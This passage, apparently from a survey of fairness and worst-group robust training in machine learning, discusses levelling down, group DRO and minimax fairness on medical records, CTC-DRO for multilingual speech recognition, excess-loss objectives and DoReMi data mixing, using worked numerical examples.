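Philosophers and lawyers use the term "levelling down" for reaching equality by making better-off people worse off without helping anyone else. The extra errors for winter and autumn are a harmless example. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found a more extreme case in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. They trained image classifiers to recognise 13 attributes in the CelebA photographs, and every existing fairness method they tested lowered accuracy for both men and women, compared with the same networks trained without it.

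The cause is the same near-perfect fit to the training data that weakened group DRO. When a network makes almost no training errors, a penalty on unequal training errors has nothing to correct. Many of the methods still narrowed the gap between groups on new images, because a network can score as fairer by getting worse. The gap, a common measure of fairness, is the difference between groups in the share of true cases found, and it is zero for a classifier that guesses or gives everyone the same answer.

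Zietlow and colleagues instead blended real images to make new training images for whichever group had the lowest accuracy at each step. With 10,000 original photographs, the worst group's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, while the difference between groups in the share of true cases found widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. The gain is small, but someone judging by that difference alone would have rejected the model that was more accurate for the worst group. With 160,000 photographs and four groups defined by sex and correct answer, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

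Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is a natural result of how developers enforce equality. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality rule. Changing the answer in a borderline case reduces accuracy only slightly, because the model was nearly as likely to be wrong as right. Developers therefore lose the least accuracy by changing borderline answers in both groups, in favour of the worse-served group and against the other. Russell also worked on the CelebA study, so the two critiques are not independent.

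Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses a larger share of cases in Black patients than in white patients. Suppose it finds 60% of future cancers in Black patients and 80% in white patients. The developer might raise the rate for Black patients to 70% by marking more borderline cases as high risk, stopping when false alarms become too common. An equality rule then requires the rate for white patients to fall to 70%. That reduction means the system misses ten more cancers for every 100 white patients who will develop the disease, and it finds no additional cancers in Black patients.

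Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Performance rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one. They acknowledge that this alone does not prove levelling down, since the advantaged group's loss might have been necessary for the disadvantaged group's gain. So they used a standard set of census records to test another rule, which required a minimum rate of positive decisions for every group. This raised the rate for women to the rate for men without lowering the rate for men, but it was less accurate than the usual method at the same degree of equality.

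A developer can set such a minimum for other measures too. The toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) can require a model to find at least 70% of true cases in every group. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) explains that minimum rates and minimax fairness both allow harm to other groups only when it helps the worst-off group, but minimax fairness treats inaccuracy as the harm. A minimum rate can target missed cancers directly, but it can also lead a model to flag far too many people, so someone still has to decide how many false alarms are tolerable.

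Levelling down also occurs outside experiments. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads to reduce differences in who sees them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the change reduced these differences by the settlement's measures, but also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities. Meta could still comply because the settlement did not require total ad views to stay the same.

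### Can equality justify the loss?

The case against levelling down rests on the idea that an outcome cannot be better if it is better for nobody. Strict egalitarians reject this because they think equality is good in itself, so an equal outcome is better in one respect even when no one gains. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who also value other things, such as welfare. A pluralist can agree that equal errors on COMPAS have some value and still conclude that they do not justify 6 more mistakes per 100 defendants in the worst-served group.

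Equality may also bring indirect benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences while courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. This temporarily made everyone worse off, but it treated all couples alike and pressured the state to extend marriage. Similarly, a developer could deliberately lower a product's accuracy for its main customers, so that nobody could sell it until it worked for everyone.

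By contrast, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents share them. Both groups lost the pools equally, but this did not help Black residents, and the closure expressed contempt for them. The social meaning of a loss thus depends on who imposes it and why, which error rates don't measure.

Levelling down is easier to defend when people compete. If two applicants want one job, an undeserved advantage for the first harms the second, and removing it helps the second. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some levelling down of this kind. A correct cancer prediction for one patient usually takes nothing from another, unless there are too few follow-up scans for everyone. The objection to equal errors is therefore strong for medical predictions and weaker when a model ranks applicants for a fixed number of places.

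*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality with a baseline for each group to make levelling down impossible. If the baseline is what each group had under average-loss training, the rule is stricter than minimax fairness. In the toy problem, it would forbid θ = 0 and even θ = −0.7, because the minority can gain only if the majority loses.

### Equal rates when the groups differ

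The proof in favour of minimax fairness assumes that both sides agree on what to measure. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) compares two ways of allocating a scarce resource. Equal opportunity gives people who need the resource the same chance of receiving it, whatever their group. The other method maximises the benefit per member of the worst-off group. The two allocations differ unless need is equally common in every group.

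Suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 40 ill in the first and 20 in the second, and a hospital can treat 30 people. Under equal opportunity, the hospital treats half the ill in each group, or 20 and 10 people. Under the worst-off rule, with benefit counted per member, it treats 15 in each group, or 37.5% of the ill in the first and 75% in the second. If benefit is counted per ill person, both rules give 20 and 10. Whether benefit is counted per member or per ill person can therefore matter more than whether the rule equalizes benefit or favors the worst-off group.

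Stricter kinds of equality can also be very costly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers decisions for which the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both the same in every group. Under such a decision, the share of a group that it flags is

FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the two rates and the base rate is the share of the group with a positive label. The difference between two groups' flagged shares is thus the difference in their base rates multiplied by the size of TPR − FPR. A small difference in flagged shares means that TPR and FPR are close together, so the decision barely separates true cases from the rest.

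If two groups of equal size have rearrest rates of 50% and 30%, and the shares flagged differ by 10 points, the theorem implies that at least 20% of all decisions are wrong. If the shares are equal, at least 40% are wrong, which is no better than flagging nobody. Minimax fairness avoids this particular limit because it does not require any rates to match. Requiring only approximate equality can also help. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) suggests letting false negative rates differ between groups by up to a set tolerance.

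### When the labels are wrong

COMPAS records arrests rather than crimes. Police do not catch everyone who reoffends, and they may arrest people from one group more often for the same behaviour. Zietlow and colleagues note that a classifier with no errors satisfies any fairness measure based on accuracy, and that other researchers call such measures "bias-preserving". If the labels are biased, a model can only score perfectly by reproducing that bias.

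Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, but police rearrest 36 of them in the first group and 20 in the second. A model that predicts rearrest perfectly has zero error for both groups, so it satisfies both minimax fairness and equal error rates. It labels 36% of the first group and 20% of the second as likely to reoffend, although 40% of each group reoffend. A model that identified all 40 in each group would appear to make 4 mistakes per 100 people in the first group and 20 in the second. Minimax training would therefore choose the first model, and the arrest data would not reveal its bias.

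## Hospital records: when changing the weights does not help

Hospital records are a good place to test worst-group training because a death in hospital is a more reliable label than an arrest. Martinez and colleagues applied their version of minimax fairness to intensive-care deaths and skin lesions, and reported large gains for the worst-served group. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tried similar methods on three hospital databases and found almost no gains. The results are compatible because the two teams defined their groups differently.

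### The part of a loss that weights can change

As described earlier, Martinez and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the best prediction is a weighted blend of the groups' own best predictions. Their theorem also splits each group's loss into two parts. With squared loss, the first is the irreducible loss, which remains even when the group gets its own best prediction, and the second is the average squared distance between that prediction and the blend. The weights affect only the second part.

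Suppose all patients have the same record, but 10% of group A and 30% of group B die. Group A makes up 90% of the patients. If a share d of a group dies, the best prediction for that group is d, which leaves an irreducible loss of d(1 − d). This is 0.09 for group A and 0.21 for group B.

| Objective | Predicted risk | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 12% | 0.090 | 0.242 | 0.106 |
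| Worst group | 30% | 0.130 | 0.210 | 0.138 |
| Either, with group as an input | 10% for A, 30% for B | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.102 |

Minimising worst-group risk moves the prediction to group B's death rate, but this cuts B's loss by only 13% because the remaining loss is irreducible.

The weights don't matter when the inputs reveal the group, as in the last row, or when the group makes no difference to the outcome. The groups' losses can still differ because of irreducible loss or, in practice, because there is too little data to find the best predictor.

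### When the outcome defines the group

For the mortality test, Martinez and colleagues used clinical notes from the public MIMIC-III database, which covers intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They formed eight groups by combining age, ethnicity (white or nonwhite) and whether the patient survived. They included survival because models trained on average loss did badly on patients who died. The smallest group made up 0.4% of the patients and the largest 57%.

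| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| Groups sampled equally | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% |

Minimax training raised worst-group accuracy by almost 54 points and lowered average accuracy by 13. Equal sampling achieved 48 of those 54 points.

The theorem explains why the weights had such a large effect. Everyone in a group has the same outcome, so the best prediction for the group is always right and the group's irreducible loss is zero. All of its loss comes from the distance between that prediction and the blend, which the weights control. The model cannot avoid the conflict by identifying a patient's group, because the group depends on whether the patient will die, which is not known in advance.

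If the only groups were "died" and "survived", changing the weights would raise or lower everyone's predicted risk without changing how the model ranks patients. For example, if 10% of patients die and both outcomes get equal total weight, a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of 50%. A developer could get the same decisions from the original model by lowering the risk threshold for predicting death. With eight groups, the weights can also shift accuracy between ages or ethnicities, but the worst-group figure does not show how much of the gain came from that shift.

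The HAM10000 dataset contains more than 10,000 images of seven kinds of skin lesion. Average-loss training produced no significant gap by age or race, so Martinez and colleagues used the diagnosis itself as the group. The rarest diagnosis made up about 1% of the images and the most common 67%. They measured loss by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities of all seven diagnoses and ranges from 0 to 2. Minimax training lowered the worst diagnosis's score from 1.38 to 0.56 but raised the average from 0.31 to 0.49. The average-loss model's 1.38 was worse than the 0.86 it would have scored by giving every diagnosis a probability of one seventh.

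Results were very different when the groups were men and women. Martinez and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict from census records whether people had a high income. The classifier was less accurate for men, but they made up 68% of the sample, so low weight in the average loss could not explain the gap. Minimax training raised men's accuracy from 80.5% to 81.0% and lowered women's from 92.3% to 91.9%. Both changes are about the size of the variation between random splits of the data.

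### Average-loss training against its rivals

Pfohl and colleagues defined groups by age, sex or race and ethnicity, without using the outcome. They predicted deaths, stays of at least seven days and readmissions within 30 days for 212,140 patients at Stanford's hospitals. They also predicted deaths in two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, with 21,139 and 30,680 patients.

For each task, they compared ordinary average-loss training on all patients with four alternatives:

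- a separate model for each group;
- equal sampling of the groups during training;
- ordinary training, with settings chosen by worst-group results;
- five versions of group DRO.

They measured each group's average loss, AUC and calibration error. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk of death will die. The calibration error is the average difference between the predicted risks and the estimated true rates.

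With few exceptions, no alternative beat average-loss training for any group, including the worst-served. On the two intensive-care databases, average-loss training was best overall and for every group. The table shows the main gains for particular groups in predicting deaths at Stanford.

| Alternative | Group that gained | Measure | Average-loss result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | Black patients | Calibration error | 0.0065 | −0.0035 |
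| Separate models | Ages 18–30 | Calibration error | 0.0063 | −0.0030 |
| Group DRO | Ages 75–90 | Calibration error | 0.0068 | −0.0037 |
| Settings chosen by worst-group AUC | "Other" race or ethnicity | AUC | 0.84 | +0.013 |
| Settings chosen by worst-group AUC | Women | AUC | 0.85 | +0.007 |

Some of these may be chance findings, since the researchers made many comparisons. The gains in AUC also came with higher overall calibration error. When patients were grouped by age, group DRO made results worse for younger patients, partly because the researchers' standard version compares raw losses, which are higher where deaths are more common. The simpler alternatives usually did better than group DRO and were easier to tune.

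A group's size was also a poor predictor of how well the model performed for it. Black patients made up 4% of the Stanford sample and white patients just over half, but the AUC was 0.82 for Black patients and 0.80 for white patients. The gap between women (0.85) and men (0.78) was larger, although women were the larger group.

The theorem may explain why the weights mattered so little. The models for the Stanford tasks were flexible neural networks whose inputs included race, ethnicity, sex and age, so they could give each group its own predictions, as in the last row of the table for groups A and B.

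Pfohl and colleagues caution that worst-group methods might still help with simpler models, smaller datasets or extremely rare groups. Their estimates for small groups were also imprecise, so they could have missed modest gains. Even if no alternative improves on a model, it can still be unfair, for example if a hospital uses its predictions badly.

### What later comparisons add

Research on medical images has found similar results. *OxonFair* cites a benchmark by Zong and colleagues in which the leading fairness methods applied during training did not significantly improve on ordinary training. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which covers images more generally, reports that well-tuned average-loss training matched or sometimes beat specialised methods. No single method was best on every dataset. Randomly altering the training images,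 a technique not designed to reduce bias, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets.

Whether a model performs equally well across groups can depend on the measure. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 models that read chest X-rays. On images from one hospital, none of the models had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but 107 had a significant difference in false positive rates. AUC for a group depends only on how the model ranks that group's patients. A model can therefore rank patients equally well within two groups but give one group higher scores, so that a single cutoff flags more of that group's healthy patients.

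Separate cutoffs can reduce such a difference without retraining the model, but they can also level down. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* compared three fairness methods on patients receiving medication for opioid addiction. All three brought the groups' error rates closer together, but adjusting the cutoffs often did so by making the rates worse for every group. The other two methods also traded off fairness against error rates, so the study does not necessarily contradict Pfohl and colleagues.

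Al Noman and Hashem (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, predicted intensive-care deaths using MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. They likewise found that methods could rank differently by accuracy or AUC than by the share of deaths found or by false alarms. Results for ethnicity, gender or insurance alone could also hide differences among people who shared one of these traits but not the others. Pfohl and colleagues looked at one trait at a time and did not compare error rates at a fixed cutoff, so their study could have missed both kinds of difference.

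A shared model with some terms specific to each group may work better than a single rule or fully separate models. *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression* tested a regression model of this kind, which had the smallest gap between groups in 10 of 15 comparisons. Separate models had fewer examples to learn from, which in one comparison narrowed the gap by making their results more uniform. As with the opioid study, a smaller gap does not prove that the worst-served group gained.

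The clearest exception involves a misleading shortcut. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) trained models on data in which an irrelevant attribute usually matched the label, then tested them on data without that link. The AUC of models trained on average loss fell by 0.10 to 0.25 across the datasets, which included chest X-rays. This is the hospital version of the waterbird problem. Pfohl and colleagues tested their models on patients from the same databases they used for training, so any shortcut that worked in training would usually have worked in testing too.

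### Three sources of a gap

If changing the weights does not help, a developer needs to know what causes the gap between groups. Chen and colleagues imagine training a model many times on different random samples and averaging its predictions. They split each group's expected loss into three parts.

- Noise is the irreducible loss.
- Bias is the loss that comes from the difference between the averaged prediction and the best possible one.
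- Variance is the loss that comes from individual models differing from the average.

The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. If one group has higher bias, the model may be too simple to fit both groups, and a more flexible model can help. Changing the weights can also help, because the distance from the blend in Martinez and colleagues' theorem is a form of bias. The remedy for higher variance is more examples from the group, and the remedy for higher noise is new inputs, such as another medical test.

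Chen and colleagues also proved that when two groups have different levels of noise, a developer can make their errors equal only by adding information or by accepting more bias or variance than the best predictor has.

Developers can train on larger and larger samples and see whether the gap shrinks. Chen and colleagues did this with a model that predicted incomes. The gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Their fitted curve suggests the gap would level off at about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. On book reviews, the squared error was 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men, but the researchers estimate that more reviews of women's books might close that gap completely.

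Their intensive-care results are hard to explain by group size. Using notes from the same hospital as Martinez and colleagues, they predicted deaths among 25,879 patients in five ethnic groups. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 71%. More data reduced the error for every group, but the improvement appeared to level off, and only some of the gaps between groups narrowed.

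The researchers then looked for the kinds of patients with the largest gaps. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. A hospital could use this result to decide where to collect more records or measure something new. The result does not show which is needed, because noise and bias are hard to estimate from records with thousands of inputs.

### How many examples to collect from each group

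*Representation Matters* gives a formula for how a group's loss falls as a developer collects more data:

loss ≈ A/(examples from the group)ᵖ + B/(all examples)^q + C.

The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group's own data, the second covers what it can learn from everyone's data, and C is the loss that more data cannot remove. Suppose age affects risk equally in two groups, but one group has a higher risk at every age. The model can learn the effect of age from both groups' data, but it can learn each group's overall level of risk only from that group's data.

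If p and q are the same for every group, the average loss is lowest when each group's share of the sample is proportional to

(population share × A)^(1/(p + 1)).

With p = 1 and the same A for both groups, a 10% minority and a 90% majority should contribute examples in the ratio √0.1 to √0.9, or 1 to 3, so the minority should supply 25% of them. Compared with a 10% share, this lowers the first term by 60% for the minority and raises it by 20% for the majority, so its average over both groups falls by 20%. The majority already has so many examples that losing some adds little to its error. Collecting extra data from a minority can therefore be the best choice even for someone who cares only about the average.

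The researchers tested this on another set of skin-lesion images, where patients aged 55 or over made up 43% of the population. The model's average performance fell sharply when these patients supplied less than a fifth of the training images. Images of younger patients seemed to improve performance on older ones very little, though the reverse was not true. For the older group, the fitted p was only 0.2, which means halving the first term would take 32 times as many images. The fitted values are uncertain, but they show how much more data this remedy can require.

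On these images, group DRO reduced group losses more than reweighting the training examples to match each group's share of the population. It helped most when one group had very few images, and its advantage shrank when the sample's mix of groups was close to the best one. So group DRO is useful partly because it makes up for a badly chosen sample.

A developer could fit the formula to a small pilot sample and use it to plan further collection. *Representation Matters* tried this with book reviews of two genres, starting with 2,500 reviews of each. On average, the recommended mix gave a lower worst-group loss than either equal numbers or the population's mix, without raising the average loss. But the recommendations varied widely between pilot samples. Over ten trials, the recommended share of one genre among 40,000 new reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%.

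In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid training many pilot models. They assume that each example has one feature that reflects the label and another that may be a misleading shortcut, and that both follow bell-shaped distributions. They then use how easily a classifier can read each feature to calculate which change in the mix of groups would raise accuracy fastest.

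They also calculated accuracy for 117,649 mixes of four groups. Equal numbers from each group gave a mean accuracy of 92.1% across the groups, but a tenth of all the mixes reached at least 91.8%. A developer may therefore not need enough rare examples to balance the data fully. Experiments on images and text support this, and for some starting mixes, changing the mix in the calculated direction improved results faster than moving it towards balance. Hospital records may fit these assumptions less well, since they contain many related measurements and the groups may differ in noise.

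A hospital that cannot find more patients from a small group may have to borrow data from elsewhere. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tested this on intensive-care deaths in eICU and MIMIC-IV. For MIMIC-IV, it treated urgent, elective and emergency admissions as separate sources and combined them in training. Adding a source changed results inconsistently across racial groups, and existing strategies for balancing the data did not explain the gaps. Chen and colleagues had recommended collecting new examples from the same population as the old ones. Patients admitted for other reasons may differ in how their records relate to their risk of death, so adding them can introduce new errors even as the sample grows.

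## Speech recognition in many languages: when group losses cannot be compared

Some groups of patients have high losses because their outcomes are hard to predict, and changing the weights cannot help them. In speech recognition, a group can also have a high loss just because its recordings are long. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) showed that such differences can lead group DRO to train hardest on the wrong languages, which sometimes leaves the worst-served language with more errors than ordinary training does.

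### Why long recordings have high losses

The researchers trained models that each recognise speech in several languages. Given a recording, a model has to name the language and then write the transcript character by character. Each language is a group.

The training data pair recordings with transcripts but do not show when the speaker said each character. A common loss for such data is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The model divides a recording into short frames and, for each frame, gives a probability to every character and to a blank. CTC converts a sequence of frame labels into a transcript by merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks, so "c, c, blank, a, t, t" becomes "cat". Many sequences can produce the same transcript, so CTC adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that produce the correct one. The loss is minus the logarithm of this total.

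The probability of a sequence is the product of one factor per frame, so it shrinks as the recording gets longer. Suppose one sequence accounts for nearly all of the correct transcript's probability, and the model gives each label in it a probability of 0.98. The loss is then 2.0 for a recording of 100 frames and 5.1 for one of 250 frames, although the model is equally sure of every frame. Longer recordings also have more sequences that lead to the correct transcript, but usually not enough to make up for this.

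Clip lengths differ a lot between languages. In one of the sets Bartelds and colleagues used, the Spanish clips averaged 11.1 seconds and the English ones 5.0 seconds. An ordinarily trained model got 7.2% of the Spanish characters wrong and 11.1% of the English ones. The researchers found that group DRO gave Spanish extra weight because its clips were long, even though it was among the best-recognised languages.

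### How one language can take nearly all the weight

Group DRO's update multiplies each weight by an amount that grows exponentially with the group's loss. If one group's loss always exceeds another's by the same gap, the ratio of their weights after T updates is

e^(step size × gap × T).

With a step size of 0.01 and a gap of 1, each update raises the ratio by only 1%, but the increases compound.

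| Updates | Ratio of weights | Higher-loss group | Lower-loss group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 73% | 27% |
| 500 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | about 22,000 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

On the bird photographs, giving the worst group more weight lowered its loss, and the weight then stopped growing. In speech recognition, part of the gap in loss between languages comes from long clips or from speech that is inherently harder to transcribe, and training cannot remove that part. The language with the highest loss therefore keeps gaining weight, and the model learns almost nothing more from the others.

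In practice, the losses changed during training, and the weights did not settle permanently on one language. In one of the runs that Bartelds and colleagues plotted, the weights swung between near 0 and near 1, and a single language had almost all the weight for long periods.

Dividing each recording's loss by its length is the obvious fix, but it made group DRO worse on the one set of languages where the researchers tried it. With one of their two models, the worst language's error rate rose from 86.6% to 91.5% when they divided by the number of frames, and to 170.7% when they divided by the number of characters. They point out that dividing the loss also reduces how much the model learns from long recordings, which contain the most information. Using the divided losses only to set the group weights might avoid this, but they do not report results for that variant.

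### Two repairs

The first repair changes how the algorithm measures a language's loss. Each training batch contains about 50 seconds of recordings from one language, and the algorithm adds up the losses in the batch instead of averaging them. A batch holds about four 12-second clips or ten 5-second clips, so the sums for different languages cover about the same amount of speech. The algorithm updates the weights only after processing at least one batch from every language.

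The second repair slows the growth of weights that are already large. Where group DRO uses the loss in the exponent, CTC-DRO uses

loss / (current weight + α),

where α is a positive constant that the developer chooses. If two languages have the same loss, the one with the lower weight now gets the larger increase.

If the losses stayed constant, the weights would stop changing once this ratio was the same for every group. The table shows those final weights for two groups with losses of 2 and 1.

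| α | Weight of the group with loss 2 | Weight of the group with loss 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 17% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

When α is near zero, the weights are proportional to the losses. Training then in effect minimises the sum of the squared group losses, a compromise between minimising the average loss and minimising the worst group's loss. As α grows, a group's current weight has less effect on its update, and the method approaches group DRO. With α = 1, the group with the higher loss in this example again ends up with all the weight, though this may take many updates. So CTC-DRO prevents one group from taking all the weight only if the developer chooses α well, and it no longer strictly minimises worst-group risk.

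### The experiment

Bartelds and colleagues took two models, XLS-R and MMS, that had already learned general features of speech from more than 400,000 hours of recordings each. The recordings covered 128 languages for XLS-R and 1,406 for MMS. The researchers trained both models further on five sets of six languages from a public benchmark, ML-SUPERB 2.0. Each set combined two languages that an earlier model recognised well, two that it recognised badly and two in between, with one hour of training speech per language. For two of the sets, they repeated the experiment with all the available data, which gave some languages more than others. Across the two models, this made 14 comparisons.

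The table below gives character error rates, which are like word error rates but count characters. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can insert any number of extra characters. Each cell gives the worst language's rate, then the average over the six languages.

| Data and model | Worst language | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 2, all data, XLS-R | Cantonese | 97.2% / 28.0% | 102.9% / 44.0% | 51.4% / 18.8% |
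| Set 2, all data, MMS | Cantonese | 66.9% / 19.5% | 105.4% / 38.8% | 48.1% / 16.4% |
| Set 5, one hour each, MMS | Japanese | 90.0% / 26.0% | 62.2% / 29.2% | 57.5% / 24.3% |
| Set 1, one hour each, MMS | Min Nan | 60.8% / 23.4% | 86.6% / 30.5% | 56.8% / 22.9% |
| Set 3, one hour each, XLS-R | Khmer | 33.2% / 17.0% | 38.0% / 25.1% | 32.2% / 17.7% |

CTC-DRO had a lower error rate on the worst language than ordinary training in all 14 comparisons, and a lower average error rate in 13. The largest reductions were 47.1% for the worst language and 32.9% for the average, both in the first row. Group DRO raised the average error rate in every comparison and the worst language's error rate in seven. Its worst result was in the second row, where the error rate for Cantonese rose from 66.9% to 105.4%.

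Group DRO apparently failed because it gave most of its weight to languages that the model already recognised well. With XLS-R on the same data, it lowered the error rate for English from 11.9% to 8.8% and for Italian from 8.1% to 6.7%, while the rate for Persian rose from 32.2% to 88.2%.

Both repairs were necessary. On set 5 with MMS, the worst language's error rate was 57.5% with both repairs, 84.6% without the matched batches, and 102.1% without the new weight update. Removing the new weight update also raised the average error rate to 97.9%.

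Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The researchers repeated the comparisons for two sets with four random starting points. On set 1, CTC-DRO improved XLS-R every time, by 17.9 points on average. On set 3, it beat ordinary training in only two of four runs with each model, and with XLS-R it was 1.5 points worse on average. The comparison also slightly favours CTC-DRO because the researchers tuned it more. They tried six combinations of its settings and chose the one with the best results for the worst language on held-out data, but they tried only two settings for group DRO and tuned only the learning rate for ordinary training.

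### Why the average could improve

Protecting the worst group usually raises the average loss on the training examples, as it did in the toy problem, because ordinary training already minimises that average. Bartelds and colleagues report a different average, the character errors on new recordings with each language counted equally. Ordinary training does not minimise this average, so protecting the worst group need not raise it.

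In the first row of the table, the ordinary model had hardly learned to transcribe Cantonese, which also left a lot of room for improvement. CTC-DRO cut the Cantonese error rate by 45.8 points. That alone lowers the six-language average by 7.6 points, and most of the remaining 1.6 points of improvement in the average came from Persian. The other four languages changed by 0.3 points or less. A large network can usually identify the language from the audio, so improving its transcription of one language need not make it worse at another.

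But the average can improve even when most languages get worse. On set 5 with MMS, Japanese improved by 32.5 points while the other five languages all got worse. Hebrew's error rate rose from 30.2% to 39.2%, and German's from 5.4% to 10.9%. The average error rate still fell because the gain in Japanese outweighed the five losses combined.

The pattern was stronger when the researchers trained XLS-R on 18 languages with all the available data. The highest character error rate fell from 95.5% to 72.9% and the average from 28.2% to 25.4%, but only five languages improved and thirteen got worse. Swati's error rate rose from 7.5% to 26.4%, and Guarani's from 9.4% to 21.1%. Speakers of these two languages lost transcripts that were probably usable, while speakers of Min Nan, now the language with the highest error rate, still had nearly three in four characters wrong. Character error rates do not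 measure this difference in usefulness, and neither the highest rate nor the average shows it.

### Subtracting the loss that nobody can avoid

CTC-DRO limits the damage from incomparable losses without making them comparable. A more general remedy is to minimise the largest excess loss of any group. A group's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss any available model could achieve for that group. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) explains that plain DRO makes sense when the distributions are about equally difficult, and proposes a calibrated version for other cases.

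Consider the two groups of hospital patients described earlier, with death rates of 10% and 30%. With squared loss, each group's excess loss is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the group's own death rate.

| Objective | Predicted risk | Loss for A | Loss for B | Excess for A | Excess for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 12% | 0.090 | 0.242 | 0.000 | 0.032 |
| Worst group's loss | 30% | 0.130 | 0.210 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
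| Worst group's excess loss | 20% | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Plain worst-group training predicts group B's death rate of 30%, because B's loss is higher than A's at every prediction between 10% and 30%. Minimising the worst excess loss gives a prediction of 20%, where both groups are equally far from their own best predictions. Raising the prediction from 20% to 30% would lower B's loss by 0.01 and raise A's by 0.03.

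In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) call excess loss "regret". They prove that if some model has low regret on every distribution in the uncertainty set, their method will find one that does nearly as well, given enough data. The method can use the same kind of game between a learner and a regulator as the minimax algorithm for crime and rearrest data.

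They also describe a case in which regret arguably makes the worse choice. Suppose model X has losses of 0 and 1 for two groups, model Y has 0.5 and 0.9, and model Z has 0.51 and 0.4. The lowest losses are 0 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, so the largest regrets are 0.6 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0.51 for Z. Minimising the worst regret selects Y, although choosing Z instead would more than halve the second group's loss and raise the first group's by only 0.01. DRO on the raw losses selects Z. The two methods differ because regret compares the first group's loss with X's loss of 0, which no model can match without doing badly on the second group.

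### Restaurant reviews among the news

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, used excess loss to train models that predict the next word. The loss of such a model is often reported as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Perplexity rose to 43 when the same 500,000 review sentences made up 10% of the training data and the rest was news.

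In the X-ray experiment with men and women, a group's share of the data and its number of examples fell together. Here the number of reviews stayed fixed, so the harm came from their smaller share of the data. Some of that harm may have occurred because every training run had the same number of steps, so the model trained on each review less often.

The researchers sorted the sentences into ten topics with a standard clustering method, then applied DRO to mixtures of topics. With raw losses, training concentrated almost entirely on news, whose words are harder to predict. So they estimated each topic's difficulty with a bigram model, the kind behind the tweet autocomplete, and subtracted that model's loss from the raw loss. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered perplexity by 5.5 points on reviews and by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

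A bigram model predicts text badly, but its estimates can be wrong as long as the error is about the same for every topic. Adding the same number to every topic's estimate does not change which topic has the highest excess loss.

### Choosing the training data for a language model

Developers of large language models have to decide how much text to use from each source, such as websites, books and scientific papers. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses group DRO to make this decision, treating each source as a group.

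1. They trained a small reference model on the default mix of sources.
2. They trained a second small model with group DRO. Its loss on each token, a word or piece of a word, was the amount by which it exceeded the reference model's loss, or zero if it did not.
3. They averaged the group weights over the second model's training and used them as the new mix for a model about 30 times as large.

The first two steps added about 8% to the computation needed to train the large model. On the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources, the share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, and the share of papers from the arXiv repository fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model predicted text from all 22 sources, including those whose share had fallen, better than a model trained on the default mix. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher,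 and it reached the other model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

Xie and colleagues suggest that models need few examples of the most and the least predictable text, and that learning from the text in between improves predictions on all of it. If so, the default mix was wasteful, and changing it did not have to make the model worse on any source. The gain was smaller when they chose the mix using only the raw loss, which favours the hardest sources.

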